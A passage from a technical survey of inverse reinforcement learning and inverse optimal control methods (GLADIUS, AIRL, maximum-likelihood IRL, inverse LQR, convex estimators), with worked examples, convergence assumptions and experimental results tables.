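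Under deterministic transitions there is only one possible next value, so it has no variance. The best ζ equals that value, which makes the correction zero, and the algorithm needs only ordinary gradient descent on Q.

### Global convergence without convexity

The squared Bellman error is not convex in Q in general, because V is a log-sum-exp of the action values. Kang and colleagues rely instead on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A function g with minimum g* satisfies it if, for some c > 0 and every θ,

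½ ‖∇g(θ)‖² ≥ c ( g(θ) − g* )

The slope can therefore be zero only at a global minimum, and it must be large wherever the loss is far above the minimum. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss g by at least ‖∇g‖²/(2L). By the PL condition, this is at least c/L times the gap between the loss and its minimum. The gap shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, as it would for a strongly convex function. The function x² + 3 sin² x satisfies the condition even though its graph bends downwards in places.

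The condition rules out nearly flat regions like the one in the previous section's two-step example, where the loss was 1.386 above its lower limit but the slope was only about 0.000015. The constant c could be at most about 10⁻¹⁰ there.

The squared Bellman error for a single state-action pair satisfies the condition. Increasing Q(s, a) lowers the term −Q(s, a) by the same amount. It may also raise the expected value of the next state, but by no more than that amount, and this value is multiplied by γ. The error before squaring therefore changes at a rate of at least 1 − γ, and the condition holds with c = 2(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, c is 0.005, so convergence may be slow. Kang and colleagues prove that the likelihood term and the average squared error over the record also satisfy the condition, and that their sum does too, although a sum of PL functions is not always PL.

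The result depends on several assumptions besides the soft-optimal expert and the known anchor rewards:

- Some setting of the parameters reproduces the true Q exactly.
- The parameters can move the outputs of Q, and those of ζ, independently at all the recorded points. Kang and colleagues argue that sufficiently wide neural networks have this property with high probability.
- The starting point, the search and the best fit all stay within a bounded region, where the functions are smooth.
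- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

Under these assumptions and a further condition linking the loss to errors in Q, the statistical part of the typical error in Q is of order 1/√N for N recorded transitions. The part due to stopping after T steps is of order 1/T^(1/4) at best, so halving it can take 16 times as many steps. The first version of the paper gave a faster rate under a stronger condition on the networks.

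These assumptions are hard to satisfy together when states rarely recur, as is typical in the large problems the method is meant for. If a state-action pair occurs only once, a sufficiently flexible ζ can match the recorded next value exactly, so the correction is zero and the bias returns. A flexible Q also has no finite best fit in a state that occurs only once, as with the shopkeeper who always orders one item. Stopping training early or using smoother networks may prevent both problems, but the convergence theorem does not cover these remedies.

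### Tests on simulated buses

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20 and rises by one, two, three or four units each period, with equal probability. Maintenance costs one unit per unit of mileage, a replacement costs five, and γ is 0.95. They observed each bus for 100 periods. The table gives the average percentage error of the recovered rewards, weighted by how often the expert made each decision. SAmQ is an earlier method that groups similar states.

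| Buses | Nested fixed point | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.44% | 4.92% | 80.55% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.52% | 1.55% | 72.17% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.12% | out of memory | 46.45% |

GLADIUS beat the nested algorithm, which is surprising because the nested algorithm had the true transition probabilities and the correct linear cost function. The weighting explains much of this result. With 1,000 buses, 71 percent of the maintenance decisions in one tally occurred at a mileage of 1, where GLADIUS was almost exactly right. At a mileage of 10, which did not appear in the tally, GLADIUS had an error of 6.4 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the nested algorithm. If new engines became more expensive, managers would run buses to higher mileages, and errors there would matter more.

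To test larger problems, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state, each redrawn every period. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24 percent with two such variables to 11.35 percent with 100. This is a good result for a problem with about 10¹³⁰ states, although only mileage affected the rewards.

The experiments provide little evidence about the correction for random transitions. The anchor action in the bus problem is replacement, which always resets the mileage to 1. Because the next state is certain, the squared temporal-difference error has no excess to correct. Random transitions still affected the last step, where the program used ζ to calculate the rewards for maintenance. A better test would use an anchor with uncertain results, such as ordinary maintenance.

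### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the two parts of the problem again, as Hotz and Miller did, but without requiring the reward to be linear in known features. The first step is classification, which means predicting the expert's action from the state. This gives an estimate of log π. The second step uses a normalisation: in each state, some weighted average of the rewards must equal a known number g(s). With weights μ(a | s), the researcher solves

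q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s′) q(s′, a′) | s, a ]

and obtains the reward directly:

r(s, a) = q(s, a) − Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s) q(s, a′) + g(s)

This reward is the member of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's family of compatible rewards for which V(s) = −Σₐ μ(a | s) q(s, a). The equation for q is linear and has one bounded solution, so if the problem is small enough to store q in a table, q can be computed directly, without a search.

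In the two-state example, suppose the researcher knows that replacement costs 4 and puts all the weight on that action. The equation then gives V = −6.62 for a new engine and −8.17 for a worn one, and the recovered costs of keeping them are 0 and 1, which are the true values. This accuracy still depends on a good estimate of how often the rare action, replacement, is chosen. If the observed replacement share for new engines were 3 percent instead of 3.55 percent, the recovered reward for keeping a new engine would be 0.25, and the recovered cost of keeping a worn one would be 0.85.

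For larger problems, the method solves the linear equation by repeated regression. Each round uses the previous q to calculate the right-hand side for every recorded transition, then fits a new q to the results. The next state is still random, but its value is calculated from the previous q, which stays fixed during the fit. This randomness therefore adds noise to the regression without biasing it, and the method needs no ζ. If the functions are linear in their parameters, each regression is convex.

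Kang and colleagues point out that a sequence of regressions like this can still diverge, even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the right answer. The 2025 paper's guarantees require, roughly, that the chosen functions can represent the result of each round and that the data cover the relevant states and actions. Its bounds separate the error in the policy from the error in solving the equation, so a researcher can see which part needs improvement. GLADIUS avoids repeated regressions but has to solve a non-convex min-max problem.

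The flexible normalisation is useful when no single action has a known reward. A researcher studying doctors, for example, may have separate data on patients' average outcomes under standard care. If outcomes measure the reward, this average gives g(s), with the doctors' policy as the weights. In the paper's experiment with 20 actions, combining behaviour with outcome data in this way recovered rewards more accurately than anchor-action methods that used behaviour alone.

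## Neural-network rewards fitted by gradient descent

The bus-engine methods either describe costs with a few parameters or fit action values first and work out the reward afterwards. A more direct option is to make the reward a neural network, r_θ(s, a), and adjust its weights θ by gradient descent. The network can learn its own features, which helps when a robot's state is a long list of joint angles and speeds. However, a network reward loses the convexity that linear rewards have under the min-max loss, and the available theorems guarantee only convergence to a stationary point.

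### Gradient descent on the policy mismatch

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, adjusted the reward until its policy matched the expert's. Their loss is

J(θ) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s) ( π_θ(a | s) − π_expert(a | s) )²

where μ(s) is the share of time that the expert spends in state s. The policy π_θ chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q* holds the action values of a strictly optimal agent. The rewards in their experiments were linear in θ, but they still met two difficulties.

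One obstacle to gradient descent was that Q* contains a maximum over actions, so it has kinks wherever two actions tie. Neu and Szepesvári proved that Q* still has a gradient for almost every setting of the reward weights θ. Its derivative with respect to a given weight is the action value of the policy that is optimal for the original reward, computed with the reward replaced by its derivative with respect to that weight. The soft-optimal model avoids the kinks because it replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp, which is smooth.

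The other difficulty was that many different weights produce the same policy or nearly the same one. Ordinary gradient descent measures a step by the change in the weights, so its path depends on how the researcher parameterises the reward. Neu and Szepesvári used the natural gradient, which measures a step by the change in the policy.

They tested the ordinary and natural gradients on a 10 by 10 grid where moves succeeded 70 percent of the time. With the original five features, the average error was 0.0011 for the ordinary gradient and 0.0051 for the natural one. They then replaced the features with random combinations of them, which can represent the same rewards. The ordinary gradient's error rose to 0.0256, while the natural gradient's fell to zero at the precision reported. The ordinary gradient eventually found good solutions, so the new features mainly slowed it down.

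Each gradient step also required solving a planning problem. Neu and Szepesvári suggested updating the reward and the policy in parallel, because a small change in the reward should change the best policy only slightly.

### What makes the problem non-convex

The min-max loss is convex in the reward, but a network's reward is not linear in its weights. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights show what this changes:

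∇²L(θ) = (∇r)ᵀ H (∇r) + Σₛ,ₐ ( μ_θ(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a) ) ∇²r_θ(s, a)

H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the rewards, and μ_θ and μ_expert are the discounted visit frequencies of the soft-optimal policy and of the demonstrations. The first term is nonnegative in every direction. The second can be negative, even with deterministic dynamics, but it is zero if the reward is linear or if the visit frequencies match. A smooth network's loss therefore cannot curve downwards at a perfect fit, but it may elsewhere.

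Flat regions can also trap gradient descent. In the earlier decision, the expert chooses the first of two actions 75 times in 100. If the second action's reward is 0 and the first's is max(0, w), the output of a common type of network unit, the best weight is log 3, or about 1.10. Gradient descent reaches it from w = 1. From w = −1 the slope is zero, so w never changes and the model predicts an even split, with a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.56.

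The transition residual can also make the likelihood of a finite record non-convex when transitions are random, even if the reward is linear.

An unfinished policy leaves the shape of the loss alone but gives the program the wrong slope. The gradient compares the expert with the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. If the program uses a partly trained policy instead, its estimate is off by

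E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ | current policy ] − E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ | soft-optimal policy for θ ]

The estimate then mixes errors in the reward with errors in the policy's training. In the earlier junction example, the expert turned left in 12.5 percent of runs and the best weight on left turns was −0.25. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the untrained policy chooses every action at random. It chooses to go in half of all runs, reaches the junction in half of those, and turns left in half of the runs that reach it, which is also 12.5 percent of all runs. The estimated gradient is therefore zero and the weight stays at 0, although the correct gradient at that weight is 0.021.

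### Alternating between the policy and the reward

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, by Siliang Zeng and three co-authors, turns the idea of parallel updates into an algorithm with a proof. Each iteration does the following:

1. Calculate the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value.
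3. Sample one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted gradients of the reward along each trajectory, and move θ by a step α in the direction of the expert's total minus the policy's.

The policy has to adapt faster than the reward changes. Only the reward update has an explicit step size, since the policy update is already fast. Under a fixed reward, each improvement shrinks the bound on the error in the action values to γ times its previous size. Changing the reward adds new error:

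eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2L ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖

Here eₖ is the largest error in the action values at iteration k, and L limits how fast those values change with θ. If no reward step is longer than Δ, the bound settles at 2LΔ/(1 − γ), which is 40LΔ at γ = 0.95. Smaller reward steps therefore reduce the bias in the gradient but slow the fit.

Zeng and co-authors set α in proportion to K^(−σ), where K is the planned number of iterations and σ is between 0 and 1. They prove that the average squared gradient over the run is of order K^(−σ) + K^(−1+σ) + K^(−1). This rate is best at σ = ½, where it is 1/√K. Making the typical gradient ten times smaller may therefore take 10,000 times as many iterations.

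This guarantee concerns only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't rule out a poor fit at a local minimum. Because it applies to an average over the run, the last iteration need not have the smallest gradient. The proof assumes exact action values and a reward whose gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ. A network with kinked units such as max(0, w) fails the smoothness condition.

For linear rewards and unlimited expert data, the paper proves that every stationary point is a global optimum. With a finite record, step 4 follows the gradient of the min-max loss, apart from the bias due to the unfinished policy, and this loss is still convex. The algorithm therefore avoids the non-convexity of the finite-sample likelihood, but only because it doesn't maximise that likelihood.

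### Simulated robots

Zeng and co-authors tested the algorithm in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using a single expert trajectory per task. They replaced the exact policy update with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The table gives returns under the true reward, averaged over six random seeds. The comparison method f-IRL fits a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

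| Task | Behavioural cloning | f-IRL | New algorithm, state-only reward | New algorithm, state-action reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better version of the new algorithm reached between 84 and 101 percent of the expert's return. Its lead over f-IRL was at most 3 percent, except on the Ant task, where it was 9 percent. Behavioural cloning did badly because one trajectory covers few states.

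A transfer test reveals more about the reward. The researchers learned a state-only reward from a four-legged "ant", then used it to train an ant with two disabled legs. The disabled ant scored 188 with this reward, 156 with f-IRL's reward and 320 with the true reward. IQ-Learn, which fits soft action values and derives a reward from them, scored −1. The learned reward was therefore useful on a different body, but the ant trained on it scored about 40 percent lower than the ant trained on the true reward.

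These tests provide little evidence about random transitions, because the physics in the standard MuJoCo tasks is deterministic once the starting position is set.

### Estimating the transitions as well

The 2022 algorithm must run its policy in the environment or a simulator, which is impossible if the researcher has only recorded data. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a first stage that estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from a separate set of recorded transitions. The algorithm then trains the policy in this estimated model, with a penalty for actions whose predicted results are uncertain. Without the penalty, the policy could exploit the model's errors.

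Zeng and colleagues show that the expected log-likelihood of the expert's actions splits into two parts:

log-likelihood = surrogate + γ/(1 − γ) × average of ( E[V(s′)] under P̂ − E[V(s′)] under P )

The average is over the states and actions that the expert visits. The surrogate is the negative of a min-max loss, computed with the estimated transitions and the penalty. The second part resembles a transition residual, but it comes from an incorrect model rather than chance. More demonstrations do not remove it, and at γ = 0.95 it is 19 times the average error in next-state value.

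The algorithm maximises only the surrogate, and its convergence guarantee has the same 1/√K rate plus a term for errors in the action values. Zeng and colleagues also prove that stationary points are global optima when rewards are linear. The surrogate problem is concave in that case, for the same reason that the min-max loss is convex, although they say it is not concave.

The model needs to be accurate only where the expert goes, and their tests show how much that accuracy matters. With the same 5,000 expert demonstrations on Half-Cheetah, the method scored 7,641 when the other data came from a mediocre policy and 11,231 when they also included expert behaviour, compared with 12,175 for the expert. On Hopper with the mediocre data, the method scored 2,453, about 20 percent below the best alternative, with a standard deviation of 717 across seeds.

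### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) replaces the explicit comparison of reward totals with a game. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. The policy then trains to make this harder, and the two keep alternating. The discriminator's estimate that an action came from the expert is

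D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) )

where f is the function being learned. The policy receives log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Summed over a trajectory, this is the return under the reward f plus an entropy bonus, so the policy heads towards the soft-optimal policy for f.

If the policy comes to match the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere and f equals log π_expert. This is the myopic reward, which reproduces the expert's behaviour but transfers badly. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

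f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The first network, g, is the reward to keep, and h absorbs the potential shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and all states are suitably linked, the optimal g is the true reward plus a constant.

This argument fails when transitions are random. Substituting the true reward for g and the true soft value for h gives log π_expert plus γ times the transition residual. The discriminator's output then depends on which next state is sampled, so the true reward no longer makes it one half everywhere.

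In a constructed example of this effect, an agent chooses "safe", which always leads to y, or "risky", which leads to y or z with equal probability. It then collects the undiscounted reward of the state it reaches, and the process ends. If y is worth 2.20 more than z, a soft-optimal expert chooses "safe" 75 percent of the time. With unlimited data and exact training of both the discriminator and the policy, AIRL's game has a resting point where y is worth only 1.29 more than z and the policy chooses "safe" 66 percent of the time. AIRL scores an unlucky arrival in z much as if the agent had chosen z, so a smaller difference in reward seems enough to explain the expert's behaviour. Ziebart's 2008 approximation underestimated the lottery prize for a similar reason.

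In Fu and colleagues' own tests on small random problems with 16 states, a state-only AIRL reward matched the true one up to a constant. A state-action reward was shaped, and it did little better than random behaviour after the transitions changed. In a maze whose walls moved after training, state-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. On the ant with two disabled legs, it scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for copying the original policy.

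Later researchers had more trouble with AIRL. Zeng and co-authors left it out of their 2022 imitation table because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. They also tried fitting rewards directly on the disabled ant, using demonstrations from the healthy one, and AIRL scored −5 while their own algorithm scored 222. They list AIRL at 130.3 for transferring an already learned reward, the same figure as in Fu and colleagues' paper, so they may not have rerun that experiment.

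Gleave and Toyer raise a problem with the evaluations. Many simulated tasks end early if the robot falls, and implementations often treat everything after that as worth zero. The robot then learns to stay upright under any reward that is always positive. On Hopper, a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent, so a high score on such a task is weak evidence that the program has learned the expert's reward. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

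### Rewards that are themselves random

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) fit a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action. The usual methods compare average returns, so they cannot distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same mean. Wu and colleagues instead compare whole distributions of returns by sorting the expert's and the policy's returns, matching them rank by rank, and penalising the reward wherever the policy's return is higher. The policy maximises a risk measure that can give extra weight to bad outcomes.

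Their theorem has the same form as the 2022 one. With the best step size, the average squared gradient of the reward loss shrinks as 1/√K. Convexity cannot provide a stronger guarantee because the loss is non-convex. This is partly due to the network, but sorting also makes the loss non-convex, even if every return is linear in a single unknown reward x.

Suppose the expert earns x or −x and the policy earns 1 or −5, each with equal probability. For x between −5 and 5, the policy's lower return is never above the expert's, so only the higher returns contribute to the loss, which is half of max(0, 1 − |x|). The loss is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 but 0.5 at x = 0, so it is not even quasi-convex. A small gradient therefore does not show how good the fit is.

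The theorem also assumes bounded rewards and exact policy improvement. The normal and skew-normal distributions in the experiments are unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

Wu and colleagues check their rewards against a measure other than a policy's score: recorded dopamine levels, which earlier work had linked to reward. They fitted the model to 159 sequences of mouse behaviour. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine was around 0.3, which is modest, but they did not use the dopamine data in the fitting.

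### Why two runs return different rewards

Researchers usually train the networks several times from different random seeds. The MuJoCo tables report scores averaged over such runs, which show how well the policies perform but not whether the learned rewards match. Ju (2019) says in *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL fits are very likely to get trapped at an inferior optimum, but offers this as motivation for a global search method, not as a measured rate.

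Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recovered wrong rewards even when the loss was close to zero, so disagreement between rewards is not evidence that gradient descent got stuck in a poor local minimum.

The decision with the 75 to 25 split illustrates both problems if the first action's reward is b + max(0, w) and the second's is b. Increasing b raises both rewards equally.

| Starting values (b, w) | Final rewards | Loss | Predicted share of the first action |
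|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.10 and 0 | 0.56 | 75% |
| (5, 1) | 6.10 and 5 | 0.56 | 75% |
| (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

The runs that started at (0, 1) and (5, 1) are equivalent, because the data do not constrain b. The run from (0, −1) failed, even though its reward values are closer to those of the (0, 1) run than the (5, 1) run's are. The failure is clear from the loss and the predicted behaviour.

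Comparing learned rewards takes more care in a larger problem. The policy left over from training may not be optimal for the final reward, so the researcher should freeze each reward and train a new policy on it until the policy stops improving. The losses must also be computed from the same demonstrations, and a difference smaller than the simulation error means little. For AIRL, the discriminator's loss is a poor guide because it depends on the policy the discriminator was paired with. Comparing the min-max losses of the frozen rewards is fairer.

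If one run has a clearly higher loss than another, it may need more training if its gradient is still large, or a restart from different initial weights if its gradient is near zero. If the losses match but the policies differ in states the expert rarely visited, the cause is probably a lack of data. If the policies differ in well-recorded states, the network can represent two separate explanations that fit about equally well.

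If both the losses and the policies match, the researcher can test whether the rewards differ only by potential shaping. This means looking for a function Φ such that

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) ≈ Φ(s) − γ E[ Φ(s′) | s, a ]

With known transition probabilities and a table of states, this test is a convex least-squares problem. If the residual is close to zero, more demonstrations from the same environment will not distinguish the two rewards. If the transitions are random and their probabilities are unknown, the test again has the double-sampling problem, and the researcher needs a simulator.

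## Noisy physical systems in which the cost can be fitted by convex optimisation

Control engineers often know the physics of the system they observe and roughly what its controller is meant to achieve. For some systems, this knowledge makes the fitting problem convex even with random disturbances. They call the problem inverse optimal control and describe the objective as a cost, which is a negative reward. States and controls are usually continuous, such as the angle of a pendulum and the torque at its hinge.

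### The linear-quadratic regulator

In the best-understood case, the state x and the control u are lists of numbers, and w is a random disturbance with mean zero:

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

The controller minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q penalises deviations from a target state, and R penalises effort. The best control is u = Kx, where the gain K satisfies

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

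P = Q + AᵀPA + AᵀPBK

Here xᵀPx is the cost-to-go, the extra future cost of starting from x. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, start from these two equations, neither of which depends on the size of the disturbances. Disturbances raise the average cost by an amount the controller cannot change, so its best response to a given state is the same as without them.

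For a scalar example, let x′ = x + u + w and let the cost be qx² + ρu². If q = 1 and ρ = 2, then P = 2 and K = −0.5, so the controller halves the deviation at each step. If q = 2 and ρ = 4, P doubles but K is still −0.5. The gain shows only that q is half of ρ. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) calls the inverse problem "trivially ill-posed" for this reason. This ambiguity is harmless, because proportional costs lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

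With several state variables, Q can remain undetermined even when R is known. In an example from Zhang and Ringh, the control changes an object's velocity v, which then changes its position p, so that p′ = p + v apart from noise. Minimising p² + u² gives the same gain as minimising p² + u² + α(v² + 2vp), for any α between 0 and 1. The added term equals α((p + v)² − p²), which is potential shaping with a multiple of p² as the potential. If each step moved the object by only half its velocity, the two costs would give slightly different controls, u = −0.94v − 0.60p for the first and u = −0.96v − 0.57p for the second with α = 0.5.

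Many real controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, apply the first control and then plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) analyses this case without disturbances. The first control has the form Mx + b, where x is the state. With one state variable and one control, M and b are two numbers, so no record can determine three cost parameters. However, any two costs that fit the controls recorded in two different states also predict the same control in every other state. With more variables, the predictions agree in every state on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the recorded states. This guarantee applies only if the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same.

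### Recovering a cost from an estimated gain

The direct approach is to try a value of q, compute its gain and compare it with the expert's. The squared difference between the gains is not convex in q, even in the scalar example. If ρ = 2 and the true q is 1, the slope at q = 196 is about 0.00005, so gradient descent starting there with a step size of 1 would need over a million steps.

Treating P as another unknown solves this problem. Once the researcher has estimated K and chosen R, the optimality conditions are linear in P and Q:

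(R + BᵀPB)K = −BᵀPA

P = Q + KᵀRK + (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK)

Q must have no negative eigenvalues and P only positive ones, and both constraints are convex. Standard software can solve the resulting semidefinite program to a global optimum. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) traces the idea to work by Stephen Boyd and co-authors in 1994. In the scalar example, K = −0.5 and ρ = 2 give P = 2 and then q = 1.

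*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) estimates the expert's gain K from recorded states and controls by least squares. If K is exact, every solution of the program is an equivalent cost, meaning one that produces the expert's gain. There are infinitely many equivalent costs when the system has fewer independent controls than state variables.

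If the estimated gain is inexact, the equations may have no solution. In the scalar example, every optimal gain lies between 0 and −1 because overshooting the target is never worthwhile, so no cost makes a gain of −1.01 optimal. Nguyen and Dao therefore propose minimising the squared violations of the two equations. This relaxed problem is still convex, but its answer can be poor. With ρ = 2 and equal weights on the violations, an estimated gain of −0.99 gives q = 196, while −1.01 gives q = 0, which puts no penalty on deviations. This violates Hadamard's third condition, that the solution depend continuously on the data.

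Nguyen and Dao tested the programs on a simulated power system with three state variables. The table gives the error in the recovered gain.

| Error in the estimated gain | Exact equations | Relaxed equations | Earlier iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 2.5 | no solution | 3.02 | 3.62 |

In the last row, the relaxed program returned a gain further from the truth than its starting estimate. A controller that did nothing would have had an error of 1.83.

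Another version uses recorded transitions instead of a model of the system. Nguyen and Dao report that its error is only 0.00002 when the estimated gain is off by 0.5. This is hard to interpret, since that estimate is the program's only information about the expert. The published constraint also appears to have a sign error, because it would rule out positive state costs. Random disturbances would bias this version because it uses squares of the next state, as in the double-sampling problem, but the simulated system has no such disturbances.

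If the expert's machine differs from the researcher's, the gain that reproduces the expert's movements may not be optimal for any Q and R. Nguyen and Dao then add a term to the cost that multiplies states by controls. With this term, every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost. One such cost is (u − Kx)ᵀR(u − Kx), which penalises departures from the expert's own rule and so, like the myopic reward, reproduces the behaviour without explaining it.

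### What goes wrong when a method ignores noise

Many methods for non-linear systems fit a cost under which the recorded path satisfies the conditions for an optimal plan. Zhang and Ringh cite a 2018 proof by Aswani, Shen and Siddiq that such methods are not consistent, so their estimates need not approach the true cost as the data grow.

The scalar example shows why. Without disturbances, an optimal path satisfies uₜ − uₜ₋₁ = (q/ρ)xₜ. With disturbances, a random push changes xₜ and uₜ, but the controller set uₜ₋₁ before the push arrived. If the true q/ρ is 0.5, fitting this equation to a long record gives −0.25, which would mean that deviations lower the cost. This happens however small the disturbances are, once the system has settled into steady random movement. Regressing each control on the current state instead gives the correct gain of −0.5.

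For linear-quadratic systems, Zhang and Ringh construct a convex estimator that needs only noisy observations of the state, not the controls. They prove that its estimate of the feedback gain is consistent even when the cost matrix Q is not identifiable.

Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, extend the approach to non-linear systems. The expert minimises a discounted cost θᵀφ(x, u), where φ lists known features. The researcher fits θ and a cost-to-go V together, using the function

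ψ(x, u) = θᵀφ(x, u) + γ E[V(x′) | x, u] − V(x)

For the true θ and V, ψ is the extra cost of choosing u once instead of the best control, so it is never negative and is zero for the expert's choices. The estimator minimises the average of ψ over the recorded decisions, subject to ψ being non-negative everywhere and its integral over all states and controls being at least 1. The integral constraint excludes constant costs.

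This problem is linear in θ and V and, like the min-max loss, is convex for any transition probabilities. The formula averages over all possible next states, so a lucky transition does not look like a good decision. Wang and colleagues approximate V and ψ with polynomials to make the problem finite. They build ψ from sums of squares, which guarantees that it is non-negative and keeps the problem convex.

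They prove that the recorded controls become optimal under the estimated cost as the polynomial degrees and the number of runs grow. The theorem assumes that:

- the researcher knows the transition probabilities, and these change smoothly with the state and control;
- states and controls stay within fixed ranges, and the starting states cover the whole range;
- the expert follows a deterministic optimal policy, and the record contains its exact states and controls.

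The estimate of θ approaches the true weights only if those weights are unique up to scale. Wang and colleagues give a simple case where they are not, since always doing nothing is optimal whether the cost is u² or u⁴.

In simulations with 400 randomly chosen quadratic costs, each fitted to 128 runs of four steps, the errors in the weights were concentrated near zero. In a second test, on a heater whose radiative heat loss depends on the fourth power of temperature, the errors shrank as the polynomial degree rose. On an inverted pendulum, about 100 samples reduced the error in the weights to around 5 percent with sixth-degree polynomials for ψ and 2 percent with tenth-degree ones. More data did not help after that, because the polynomials limited the accuracy.

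The pendulum in that test had no disturbances, which violates the smoothness assumption. The evidence about noise therefore comes mainly from the other two systems. Wang and colleagues also recorded an expert controlling a noisy pendulum whose parameters differed by 5 percent from the assumed ones. From a starting angle outside the recorded range, a controller using the recovered cost did better than behavioural cloning, although they show only one such run.

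### A convex likelihood for a random controller

Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, model an agent that chooses its controls at random. It minimises its expected cost plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its behaviour and a reference behaviour, such as that of a similar machine. The best policy is

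π(u | x) ∝ q(u | x) exp( −D(x, u) − E[ c̄(x′) | x, u ] )

where q(u | x) is the reference policy, D(x, u) is the divergence of the real transition probabilities from the reference ones, and c̄ is the cost-to-go. If the reference policy is uniform and the reference transitions match the real ones, this is the soft-optimal policy with β = 1. The agent chooses only its controls, whereas some earlier convex methods assumed that it could choose the next state directly.

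Garrabe and colleagues then assume that the cost-to-go is a weighted sum of known features, c̄(x′) = −wᵀh(x′). The likelihood loss for a recorded control û in state x is, up to a constant,

−E[ wᵀh(x′) | x, û ] + log Σᵤ q(u | x) exp( −D(x, u) + E[ wᵀh(x′) | x, u ] )

Like the loss of the 2008 path model, this loss is a linear term plus a log-sum-exp of linear functions, so it is convex. The transition probabilities can be non-linear, random and different in every period, because they affect the loss only through the expected features, which the researcher computes before fitting.

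The assumption about the cost-to-go makes the loss convex. The paper cites Ziebart and colleagues for this assumption, but they assumed a linear reward, under which the likelihood loss can be non-convex. Garrabe and colleagues fit the cost-to-go directly and can then subtract its future part to obtain the cost. If the cost must also be the same in every period, or depend on only a few features, the weights for successive periods must satisfy non-linear equations, and convexity is no longer guaranteed.

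None of the experiments tests this step, because they all use an agent that looks one step ahead, for which the cost-to-go is the cost of the next state. The likelihood loss for such an agent is convex whenever the cost is linear, and the counterexample for random transitions needed two periods.

In a pendulum simulation, the program took an average of 40 seconds to fit a cost to about 300 decisions, and the discrepancy between the fitted and true costs was 0.0016. A causal-entropy method took 25 minutes, with a discrepancy of 0.0047, and a maximum-entropy method took 28 minutes, with a discrepancy of 0.124. The two slower methods assume an agent that plans further ahead than this one did, which may explain part of the difference. A controller derived from the recovered cost balanced the pendulum, but the reference policy already came from a controller that could balance a lighter pendulum.

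Garrabe and colleagues ran the hardware tests on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible 3 by 2 metre laboratory, and added artificial noise to the measured positions. They recorded four runs towards a corner and fitted a cost with 15 features, each the squared distance to a different point. Robots that used this cost reached the corner from new starting positions. In a second test with obstacles, the fitted cost had large weights on the features near the obstacles and the destination, and the robots again arrived safely.

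The 15 weights in the first test were not identifiable. Any weighted sum of squared distances to fixed points has the form a(p₁² + p₂²) + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + constant, where p₁ and p₂ are the robot's coordinates. So only three combinations of the weights affect behaviour, and the loss is flat in the other 12 directions.

### Which assumptions hold in robotics

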